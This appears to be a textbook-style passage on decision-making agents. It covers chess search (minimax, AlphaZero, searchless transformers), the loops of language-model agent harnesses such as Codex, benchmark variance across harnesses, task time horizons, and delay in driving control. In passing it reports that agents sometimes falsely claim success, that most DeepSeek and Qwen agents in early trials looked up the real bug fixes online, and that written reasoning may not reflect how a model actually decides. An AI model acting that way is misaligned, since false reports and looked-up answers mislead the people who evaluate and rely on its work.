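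This shortcut is called *alpha-beta pruning*. Alpha is the score the player is already sure of getting, and beta is the corresponding limit the opponent can enforce. Any line outside these limits can't affect the decision, so minimax with pruning always finds a move of the same value as minimax without it.

The savings depend on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it examined B first, then C, then A, it would have to score all nine positions. With 30 moves and 30 replies, the best possible order reduces the work from 900 positions to 59. With two moves by each side, it reduces the work from 810,000 positions to 1,799. Strong programs therefore sort the moves with a shallow search before searching deeper. Stockfish also continues past its normal depth until captures are complete. It skips some lines that merely look unpromising, which saves more time but can cause it to miss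 a good move.

### AlphaZero's selective search

AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues presented in 2017, learned its own evaluation function. Its neural network takes a position and produces a *value* and a *policy*. The value predicts the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and the policy gives a probability for each move. AlphaZero uses both to decide which lines to search.

It builds its search tree through repeated simulations. Each one starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the tree doesn't contain yet. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the value to the running average of every move along the way, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. At each position on the way down, the simulation follows the move with the highest

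$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the move's average value so far, $P$ is the probability the network gave it, and $N$ is the number of earlier simulations that tried it. The constant $c$ determines how strongly the search favors moves it has rarely tried. Suppose there are three legal moves, 100 simulations have passed through the position, and $c = 2$:

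| Move | Average value | Network's probability | Visits | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.65 | 80 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 19 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| C | −0.40 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

A has the best average, but the next simulation tries B because the search has examined it less. B's bonus shrinks with each visit, so if its average stays at 0.20, the search returns to A after four more simulations. When time runs out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. DeepMind's researchers designed the formula by hand, but *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that the resulting distribution of visits closely approximates the solution of a standard optimization problem.

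AlphaZero learned by playing 44 million games against itself, with 800 simulations per move. Training adjusted the network's value estimate toward the result of each game, and its policy toward the share of search visits each move had received. The network thus learned to predict what the search would find before running it, and these better predictions improved later searches.

In a match of 100 games, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 28 times and drew the other 72. It searched 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging the evaluations of positions also helped. A learned evaluation sometimes makes large errors, and minimax tends to pick them out because a maximizing player will choose an overrated position, whereas averaging partly cancels the errors out.

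### Choosing without search

AlphaZero's policy can also choose moves without search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested how well a network could play this way. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion examples. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters, the type of network used in language models, to predict these estimates. To play, the program uses the network to score each legal move and makes the one with the highest score.

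The table below shows how it compared with other programs in a tournament and on 10,000 puzzles. Ratings are on the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them.

| Program | Searches when choosing? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
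| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Against people on Lichess, the transformer reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, but against other programs there it reached only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons: people resign lost positions, while programs play on; the two groups' ratings may not be comparable; and programs may punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

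The network also needed help finishing games. In an overwhelming position, many moves have a winning chance near 100%, so the network sometimes switched between winning plans without completing any. When its five best moves all scored above 99%, the researchers let Stockfish check them and choose one. The network therefore achieved its grandmaster rating with a search program's help in won positions.

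What the network learned is open to dispute. Ruoss and colleagues argue that it can't have memorized its answers, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data. They conclude that it learned an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. The first claim is convincing, but the second doesn't follow from it. A network could also score new positions well by combining patterns, such as an exposed king and an undefended rook, without representing any future moves. Deeper networks solved more puzzles, up to about 16 layers. This could be because later layers compute moves further ahead, but extra layers can also help a network recognize more complicated patterns.

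Looking inside a network gives more direct evidence. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Erik Jenner and others, which found that the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero, encodes tactical continuations as well as the current position. This makes it more plausible that Ruoss and colleagues' network also learned to look ahead, but that network was trained differently and might work differently.

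Newer Leela networks of similar size play better than their model and need less computation. Bhaskar and colleagues describe one with 240 million parameters as nearly superhuman without any search.

### Language models at the board

General language models play much worse, though they have improved. In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues estimated ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a scale where the median grandmaster has 2730. By the Elo formula, the two models would score about 2% and 5% against such a grandmaster. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. *chessbench-llm-failures* (2026), a brief and less reliable summary of another benchmark, describes the best language models' play as novice-level, so these ratings are quite uncertain.

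Bhaskar and colleagues also built Queen, a small language model rated 2697, by connecting an ordinary language model to a Leela network. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that the Leela network alone is rated 2987, while the language model without it is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Most of Queen's chess strength therefore comes from the Leela network.

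Results on puzzles are similar. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) contains 100 new positions, each with a single best move. At its release in December, every leading model solved fewer than 40% of them, while the two best of five human players each solved 75% of a sample. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly cheaper models on a different set of puzzles, and the models' scores ranged from 6% for GPT-4o Mini to 55% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

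Language models also make illegal moves. Shannon considered it trivial to write a program that merely plays legally, and AlphaZero never makes an illegal move because its program sets the probability of each one to zero. A language model usually has no such filter and has to work out from text where the pieces are and how they can move.

Models make far fewer illegal moves when they are given a list of the legal ones. In *ChessArena* (2025), a small model with extra chess training made illegal moves 30.7% of the time without the list and 0.2% with it. For the larger Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, the rate fell from 8.7% to 0.3%. This suggests that the models often lost track of the position or of how the pieces move. But a low rate with the list doesn't show that a model is tracking the board, since even a random choice from the list is legal.

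Some models track the board fairly well. OpenAI's o3 played "blindfold", without a description of the board or the list of legal moves, and only 2.1% of its answers were illegal moves. That rate is still too high for a whole game. If each move independently had a 2.1% chance of being illegal, a player would have a 57% chance of making at least one illegal move in 40.

Some reported errors come from the format of the answer rather than from misjudging the board. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) counts unreadable answers as illegal moves, and 14.4% of Claude Opus's answers weren't in valid notation. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), 62% of errors were answers that contained no recognizable action, and 38% were illegal moves. Lesort and colleagues gave the models a list of legal moves and still found error rates from 0.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to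 9.0% for Muse Spark 1.2. They attribute these errors partly to formatting.

### When the computation happens

The transformer and AlphaZero with search each solved more than 95% of the same 10,000 puzzles, so they must have agreed on at least 91% of them. Someone who saw only those answers couldn't tell which program had searched. The difference shows up in unusual positions, such as winning positions where several moves get the highest possible score. In one game, a smaller, 9-million-parameter version of the transformer could force checkmate in three moves or five. Both options had the highest score, and it chose the slower one. A search program that counts the moves to checkmate would have chosen the faster one.

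A language model's written reasoning is not a reliable guide to how it chooses a move. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* attributes the chess skill of its Gemini 3 models to pattern recognition instead of brute-force calculation, and points to the chess concepts in their written "thoughts". Those thoughts may accurately describe how a model chose its move, but the model could also write them without using them to make the choice.

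The programs also differ in when they do their computing. A complete table would require all of it before the game, while Shannon's program does nearly all of it during the game. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to do the search while preparing their training data, which took the equivalent of 24 years of continuous computing. Their network then plays without repeating the search.

During training, AlphaZero's network repeatedly learns to reproduce the results of its search, and Queen does something similar with written analysis. Queen's language model analyzes a position and the positions that follow its most promising moves. A program combines these analyses into a better explanation, and the model then trains to produce that explanation directly. Over seven rounds, this raised the model's rating from 1782 to 2697.

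Computing in advance makes choices fast, which matters most when the world keeps moving while the agent decides. But it also ties the agent to the conditions it was trained under. If stalemate became a win instead of a draw, a programmer could change one line of Shannon's program and it would start looking for stalemates at once. Ruoss and colleagues' network would keep treating them as draws until someone retrained it. Search at the moment of choice can also correct a network's mistakes. AlphaZero's rating was nearly 500 points higher with 400 simulations than with its value network alone.

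### An environment that chooses back

From White's point of view, Black is part of the environment. If Black always replied with the same probabilities in the same position, chess would be an ordinary Markov decision process, and White could choose the move with the best average result. Minimax assumes that Black will choose the move that is worst for White, so it doesn't need to estimate these probabilities.

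If the scores are exact, that assumption guarantees White at least the minimax value against any opponent, and more if the opponent makes a mistake. Chess has no hidden information and no dice, so every position is either a forced win for one side or a draw with best play. Shannon imagined two perfect players sitting down and looking at the pieces for a moment, after which either one would resign or both would agree to a draw.

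Real programs can only approximate the scores, so their guarantee is weaker. Minimax search treats the opponent as using the same evaluation function as the program and looking no further ahead. If Black looks two moves further, a line that seems safe to White may lose.

Minimax can also waste chances against a weak opponent. Suppose White can either force a draw or set a trap that wins if Black misses the only good reply and loses if Black finds it. With 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, minimax values the trap at −1 and takes the draw. But if Black misses the reply 80% of the time, the trap is worth $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ on average. White should set the trap whenever the chance of a mistake is above 50%. Programs such as Maia, which predict the moves of human players at a given skill level, could estimate that chance.

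The estimate may not stay accurate, though, because an opponent who has fallen for a trap once may recognize it the next time. The opponent's memory then becomes a part of the environment state that White can't observe. Similarly, anyone who finds a way to beat a predictable program can play the same game again. Ruoss and colleagues therefore added a little randomness to their program's first five moves. A perfect chess player wouldn't need randomness, because knowing its moves in advance wouldn't help anyone beat it. But in poker, where players hide their cards, even the best strategy has to be partly random.

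Minimax assumes that whatever is good for one player is equally bad for the other. This is true in chess but not in most encounters between agents. For example, two drivers who meet at a junction both want to avoid a crash. A driverless taxi that expected every other car to try to hit it would never judge it safe to drive.

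## Acting through tools: language model agents

A language model can't edit a file or run a test by itself. It takes in text and produces *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and it retains nothing between calls. *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses* (Grootendorst, 2026) assigns both action and memory to the harness.

A language model agent acts by writing *tool calls*, which are pieces of text in an agreed format that name a tool and give the values to use with it. When the harness finds a tool call in the model's output, it runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model receives next.

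### One bug fix in Codex

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose harness is public. Suppose a user asks Codex to fix a failing test in a program that renews yearly subscriptions. The program finds the renewal date by adding one to the year. It crashes on a subscription that began on 29 February 2024, because 2025 has no such date.

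Codex first assembles a prompt, which starts with a message from OpenAI's server, descriptions of the available tools, and general instructions. Codex then adds a list of the folders it may write to, the rules for when it must ask for permission, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder, and finally the request. Each tool description gives the tool's name, purpose, and arguments. The shell tool, for instance, runs commands on the user's computer, and its arguments include the command, the folder to run it in, and a time limit.

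The run might then go as follows.

| Model call | Tool call in the output | Result that Codex adds to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | One of 38 tests fails, with an error in line 12 of `renewal.py` |
| 2 | Show `renewal.py` | The text of the file |
| 3 | Edit line 12 to use 28 February if the date doesn't exist | The edit succeeded |
| 4 | Run the tests | The same test fails because it expects 1 March |
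| 5 | Edit line 12 to use 1 March instead | The edit succeeded |
| 6 | Run the tests | All 38 tests pass |
| 7 | None, only a message to the user | The loop ends |

The same model handles all seven calls, and only the prompt changes. Each time, Codex resends the whole earlier prompt with the latest tool call and its result added at the end. The loop is closed because the test result after the fourth call changes the edit in the fifth. If the agent had looked at both the program and the test in the second call, it could have finished two calls sooner.

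Codex ends the loop when the model writes a message to the user without calling a tool. It doesn't check whether the bug is gone, so the model could have ended the loop after its first edit by announcing success. Agents sometimes claim success falsely. The message can also be a question. If the user replies, Codex adds the reply to the history and starts the loop again.

The harness also determines which tool calls to carry out. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes what the model proposes from the action the harness executes. If the model outputs a command to delete a folder and the user refuses permission, the agent has proposed a deletion but hasn't performed one.

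### Agents and workflows

The software developer Simon Willison collected 211 definitions of "agent". In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settles on one for agents built on large language models (LLMs): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." He leaves open who sets the goal, because one model can set a goal for another. He takes "to achieve a goal" to mean that the loop has a stopping condition. But the loop in Codex stops when the model stops calling tools, whether or not it has achieved the goal.

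Anthropic's *Building Effective Agents* (2024) distinguishes *workflows*, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in code, from agents, in which the model chooses the next step as it goes. A workflow for the renewal bug might ask the model which file contains the mistake, ask it for a corrected version, and run the tests. This costs a predictable amount and is easy to check. But if the bug came from an outdated library, the workflow would have no step for updating it, whereas an agent with a shell could do so.

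Guo and colleagues treat workflows as an earlier phase of agent engineering. They say workflows improve the input to each model call but have no structural way to detect mistakes or recover from them. Some workflows do have one. For example, a program that runs the tests and asks the model for another correction whenever they fail is a closed loop. It differs from Codex in that the programmer has already decided what happens after a failure.

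### The same loop in symbols

Zhang and colleagues write one step of the loop like this:

$$x_t \sim \Omega(\cdot \mid e_t), \qquad o_t = \mathrm{Observe}(x_t, \mu_t),$$

$$c_t = \mathrm{Context}(g, o_{\le t}, \mu_t), \qquad y_t \sim M(\cdot \mid c_t).$$

The environment state $e_t$ includes every file on the computer. Running the tests produces a raw signal $x_t$, perhaps thousands of lines long, which the harness may shorten to an observation $o_t$. The harness then builds the context $c_t$ from the goal $g$, the observations so far and its own stored records $\mu_t$. The model $M$ produces the output $y_t$, the harness carries out any tool call it approves, and the environment moves to its next state.

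*MedicalHarness* (2026) reduces the harness to three procedures, which build the context, update the stored state and test whether to stop. Both papers define the agent as the model and harness together, although one could also define it as the model alone.

Under their definition, the policy combines the model's probabilities with the harness's rules for handling the output, so changing either one changes the policy.

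In Sutton's model, an agent computes each new state from the previous one without going back over the history, whereas Codex keeps the history. As long as the history fits in the context window, the agent state contains everything the agent has observed. The language model may still fail to use a line it received 50 steps earlier.

### When the history no longer fits

The context window has to hold both the prompt and the model's answer, and an agent can fill it by making hundreds of tool calls in one turn. Once the history passes a set length, Codex *compacts* it, replacing it with a shorter list of items. In an early version, the model wrote a summary in response to a special instruction. OpenAI's server now returns a list that includes an encrypted item, which Bolin says preserves the model's understanding of the conversation.

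A belief state can replace the history because it preserves everything relevant to future observations, but a summary may leave some of it out. If a summary records that the renewal bug is fixed but omits that the test expects 1 March, the agent can reread the test file. But if it omits the user's early instruction never to touch the billing folder, that instruction may not be in any file. Compaction is therefore more dangerous for facts that exist only in the conversation.

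Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured what happens without compaction. They compared Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a single shell tool, on bug fixes from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Claude Code and OpenCode compact the history, while mini-SWE-agent stops when the history no longer fits in the model's context window. With the model Qwen3.8-27B and 45 hard tasks, 11 mini-SWE-agent attempts ended this way, compared with at most one in each of the other harnesses. But the other two also failed most of those 11 tasks, so compaction turned few of the failures into successes.

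Compaction matters more when the context window is small. Liu and Han cite work by Sydney Lewis (2026) in which a set of context-management methods nearly doubled a small model's score with a window of only 20,000 tokens.

An agent can also store information outside the context by writing notes to a file and reading them later. Willison regards the conversation as the agent's short-term memory and suggests adding long-term memory through extra tools. The agent keeps part of its memory in the environment, much as the thermostat relies on the heater to stay on or off. The notes survive compaction and the end of the session, but the agent has to know that the file exists and spend a step reading it, and someone else may have changed it in the meantime.

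### What resending costs

Because the model retains nothing between calls, the harness has to supply the history again at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, step 1 processes 1,000 tokens, step 2 processes 2,000, and so on. Over 100 steps the total is

$$1{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \cdots + 100) = 5{,}050{,}000,$$

although the history contains only 100,000 tokens at the end. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total.

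*Prompt caching* avoids most of this work. The server saves its computation for a prompt and reuses it when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. In the example, 4.95 million of the 5.05 million tokens are repeats. Bolin notes that with caching, the model's computation grows in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square, although Codex still sends the full text each time.

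How much money this saves depends on the provider. According to Liu and Han, the vendor of DeepSeek-V4-Flash charges 3.3% of the full input price for cached tokens, and the vendor of GLM-5.3-Flash charges 28.7%. At those rates, caching would cut the input cost in this example by about 95% and 70% respectively.

Caching works only if the beginning of the prompt stays the same, so when the user switches to another folder, Codex adds a message at the end instead of correcting the earlier one. An early version of Codex sometimes listed the same tools in a different order. The tool descriptions come near the start of the prompt, so the server had to reprocess everything after them. At step 100 of the example, that would mean processing up to 100,000 tokens instead of 1,000.

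Compaction also reduces the total. If the harness replaced the history with a 5,000-token summary after step 50, the 100 steps would process about 2.85 million tokens, including those processed to write the summary.

Harnesses also differ in how many tokens they send to the model before the task begins. Liu and Han counted 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions for Claude Code, 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. The shortest prompt doesn't always lead to the lowest total token use. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three because the model took 141 steps in it, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

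### Functions, commands, code and screens

Suppose an agent has to rename a function that appears in 40 files. With a *named function* for editing a file, it would make 40 calls. The harness can check the arguments of every call before running it, and a designer can choose which functions to include. An airline's agent might have a function for changing bookings but none for issuing refunds. But the agent can do only what somebody anticipated.

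With a *shell command*, the agent could rename the function in all 40 files at once. A single shell tool gives access to every program on the computer, so the possible actions are practically unlimited. Shell commands are also much harder for the harness to check for safety, because one line can combine a harmless command with a destructive one.

The agent could instead write code that goes through the files and skips any place where the same word means something else. Code can contain loops and conditions, and its intermediate results don't have to enter the context. For example, a script can read a million lines of records and return only the number of errors.

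Some software has only an interface made for people. An agent can still use it if the harness sends the model a picture of the screen and the model replies with a position to click or text to type. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which Willison mentions, controls a web browser. *Screen control* works with almost any program, but each action accomplishes little. Changing a booking might take 15 clicks instead of one function call, and any of the clicks could go wrong.

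Codex's planning tool is unusual because it mainly changes the agent state, whereas the shell tool changes the environment. The model calls the planning tool to update its task plan. The call changes nothing in the user's files, but it becomes part of the history, so later model calls can use the plan.

Agents often need tools from other companies, such as a calendar or a weather service. Connecting ten harnesses to 50 services separately would take 500 connections. With a shared protocol, each harness and each service only has to implement the protocol once, for a total of 60 implementations. The most widely used protocol is the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. It standardizes how a service lists its tools, how it describes their arguments, and how a harness calls them and receives the results.

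A common format doesn't make tools reliable or safe. Codex restricts its own shell tool to certain folders, but these restrictions don't apply to tools from MCP servers, so the servers have to enforce their own. A server can also change its list of tools during a conversation, which forces Codex either to work from an outdated list or to lose the benefit of caching.

### What the early experiments found

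Two well-known experiments suggested that the loop and the tools make a large difference. In *ReAct* (2022), Yao and colleagues asked a language model to alternate between writing a thought and taking an action, with the result of each action added to its prompt. In text-based household tasks, such as finding an object and putting it somewhere, the best version succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 45% for the best version without the written thoughts.

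*SWE-agent* (Yang et al., 2024) used the same model with different tools. With ordinary shell commands, GPT-4 Turbo fixed 11% of 300 software bugs. With special commands for searching, viewing and editing files, it fixed 18%. The editing command rejected edits that would introduce syntax errors, so the agent learned of these mistakes immediately.

These results come from models that are now far out of date, and the same techniques may no longer help. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four harnesses on customer service tasks, and the ReAct harness did worst with all three. But there were only 15 tasks, and repeating a run could change a score by two tasks, while changing the harness changed GPT-4o's score by up to four. The ReAct harness may have done worst because newer models have learned in training to reason and to call tools in a standard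 format, so the ReAct instructions now hinder them more than they help.

Special file tools also seem to matter less for coding than they did in 2024. Liu and Han compared Claude Code, which has such tools, with mini-SWE-agent, which has only a shell. Their average scores across four models and about 445 bug-fixing tasks differed by only 0.2 points. In another test, Liu and Han removed either the editing tools or the shell from Claude Code, and the number of tasks Claude Opus 5 solved, out of 45, changed by at most one.

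### One model in several harnesses

A model's reported score can differ substantially between harnesses. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the SWE-bench Pro benchmark in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The paper warns that people often read such scores as measurements of the model alone.

Most comparisons of this kind rest on a single run in each harness. Liu and Han point out that in an earlier study, ten runs of the same model and harness differed by up to six points. They therefore compared the effect of changing the harness with the effect of rerunning the same one. The agents had no internet access because in early trials 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen agents had looked up the real fix on GitHub.

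The table gives the number of hard tasks solved, out of 45, by five of their seven models. Each number is a separate run.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |

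No harness is best for every model. At the median, rerunning the same harness changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, and switching harnesses also changed 13%. Switching models changed 26%. These results suggest that the model influences an agent's output more than the harness does, at least for bug fixing with well-developed harnesses. Grootendorst, by contrast, suggests that the harness may matter as much as the model, or more.

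Some combinations of model and agent software work unusually well or badly. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved clearly more of the hard tasks in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. Yet on the larger set of mostly easier tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in Claude Code or mini-SWE-agent. This may be partly because Claude Code prompts the model to continue when an answer reaches its length limit, but OpenCode doesn't. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended at the limit, 33 failed.

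The choice of harness can greatly affect cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in the number of tasks solved.

Zhang and colleagues covered more kinds of work, including customer service and office tasks that last several simulated days. They combined four harnesses with four models and collected more than 52,000 runs. OpenCode did best overall, but the ranking of the harnesses again depended on the model and the benchmark. The researchers also recorded separately whether each run finished properly and whether it solved the task. A single success rate can't distinguish an agent that finishes cleanly without fixing a bug from one that fixes the bug and then crashes.

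Harnesses may matter more outside coding. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similar the rankings of the same models are across different harnesses, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The result was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce published research, but only 0.15 for a benchmark of tasks on websites. The website figure is very uncertain, with an interval from almost 0 to 0.58. Still, someone who tested models for web browsing in a single harness could easily pick the wrong model.

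A poor connection between the parts can also make a capable system perform badly. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one harness scored 19.1% when connected to the benchmark with minimal code and 73.4% with a complete adapter. A low score may therefore reflect the test setup rather than what the model or the harness can do.

### Small errors over long tasks

Even a reliable agent can fail at a long task if each step has a small chance of ruining the task. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $n$ steps succeed with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.99$, an agent completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time.

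A closed loop improves these odds because the agent can notice and undo mistakes, as when the test in the renewal example revealed the wrong date. If the agent undoes four out of five mistakes, only 0.2% of steps leave a lasting mistake, and the chance of success rises to $0.998^{100} \approx 0.82$.

| Errors the agent undoes | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
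| Four in five | 98% | 82% | 37% |
| Nineteen in twenty | 99.5% | 95% | 78% |

Undoing four errors in five has the same effect as making a fifth as many, so the agent can work for five times as many steps with the same chance of success. The table doesn't count the extra steps that corrections take. It also applies only if the agent can reverse its mistakes, which it can usually do with an edit to a file but not with an email or a payment.

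The assumption that errors are independent is poor. If an agent misunderstands the request in its first step, the mistake affects everything it does afterward. The misunderstanding also stays in the context, and the model treats it as established in later calls. A second check by the same model may miss the problem for the same reason the first did.

Some tasks are also harder for a given agent than others. Suppose an agent makes a lasting error in 0.1% of steps in half of its tasks, and in 1.9% of steps in the other half. The average error rate is still 1%, but the agent completes 53% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if the rate were 1% in every task. For 500-step tasks, the figures are 30% and 0.7%. Almost all of the 500-step tasks it completes are from the easier half.

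Liu and Han's repeated runs suggest that real tasks vary greatly in difficulty, and that an agent's failures depend much more on which task it has than on random slips along the way. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for instance, solved about half of the 45 hard tasks. If it had a 50% chance of solving each task, two runs would have disagreed on about half of them. Across all the models, the typical disagreement was only 13%.

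### How long a task can agents complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes human experts, not by the number of steps. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent's *50% time horizon* is the length of task it is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. An agent with a ten-hour horizon may take much more or less than ten hours to complete a task of that length.

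In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to models being more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were by then doubling about every 3.6 months.

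For a rough estimate, suppose each minute of human work counts as one step, and each step has the same independent chance of a lasting error. A 110-minute horizon then implies one such error in about 160 steps, and a 27-hour horizon implies one in about 2,300. An agent that made a mistake in 1% of its steps would have to correct about 96% of those mistakes to reach a 27-hour horizon.

Under the same model, with a constant chance of error, the 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, because $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5 \approx 0.32$. METR's first estimate of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, in December 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes. The model therefore implies an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. The agent completed many long tasks but also failed a fair number of short ones, as we would expect if some tasks are hard for reasons unrelated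 to their length.

The horizon estimates are imprecise. In early 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the tests then contained few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long people would need for them instead of timing anyone.

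Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects the level of METR's time horizons more than their growth. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) finds that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may have timed stronger experts on the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time, but this has not been tested.

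Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks which take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for the models than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in human time.

It is also unclear how well results on checkable tasks carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated METR horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the estimates from the models' scores on other benchmarks, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. But the companies' internal work is also messier than METR's tasks. In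 the renewal example, the agent learned from a test that the date should be 1 March. Without that test, it might well have stopped at 28 February.

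## Acting while the world moves: driving and robots

Unlike a chessboard, traffic keeps moving while a driving system processes its camera images, so the situation has already changed a little by the time the system acts.

At 30 meters per second (about 67 mph), a car travels 6 meters during a delay of 0.2 seconds and 150 meters during a delay of 5 seconds. If it then brakes at 6 meters per second squared, it needs another 75 meters to stop, for a total of 81 meters with the short delay and 225 with the long one. At half the speed, the totals are about 22 and 94 meters. A driver who needs time to think can therefore slow down, although a slow car on a freeway is also a hazard.

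### How delay turns correction into oscillation

Delay can also make a sensible correction harmful. Suppose a car is one meter to the right of the lane's center. At each step it steers to remove 1.2 times the offset it observes, which is slightly too much. If the observation is current, the offset $x$ follows the rule

$$x(t+1) = x(t) - 1.2\,x(t) = -0.2\,x(t),$$

so each step leaves a fifth of the error, on the other side. If the observation is one step old, the rule becomes

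$$x(t+1) = x(t) - 1.2\,x(t-1).$$

The table shows both cases for a car that was also one meter off center at the step before the first one shown. Negative numbers mean the car is left of center.

| Step | Offset with current observations (m) | Offset with observations one step old (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −1.40 |
| 3 | −0.01 | −1.16 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
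| 5 | 0.00 | 1.91 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 1.29 |
| 7 | 0.00 | −1.01 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −2.55 |

At step 1, the car is almost centered, but its latest observation still shows it a meter to the right, so it makes the full correction again. From then on, the swings grow by about 10% per step.

Smaller corrections would help. Without delay, the car settles with any multiplier between 0 and 2. With a delay of one step, the multiplier has to be below 1, and with a delay of five steps, it has to be below about 0.28. With a one-step delay, a multiplier of 0.25 reduces the offset to 0.75, 0.50, 0.31 and then 0.19 meters without overshoot, but the correction takes several steps, while a car with undelayed observations could make it in one.

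The car could instead predict where it is now. If it remembers its last correction and has an accurate model of how it responds to steering, it can add that correction to the old observation to get its present offset. The offsets then match those in the no-delay column. This is one reason to have a world model even when the agent can always look again, which is what Brooks recommended his robots do. But the prediction accounts only for the car's own actions, so the car still won't notice a gust of wind until one step later.

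### Loops inside loops

Engineers have long dealt with delay by dividing driving among several loops, so that slow calculations don't hold up fast ones. One example is Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe that won the 2007 Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars held by the US defense research agency DARPA. It drove 85 km among other moving cars at up to 48 km/h. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) describes three layers of planning above a controller that turned the wheel and worked the pedals.

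| Loop | What it chooses | New information that could change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Which streets to take | A road turns out to be blocked |
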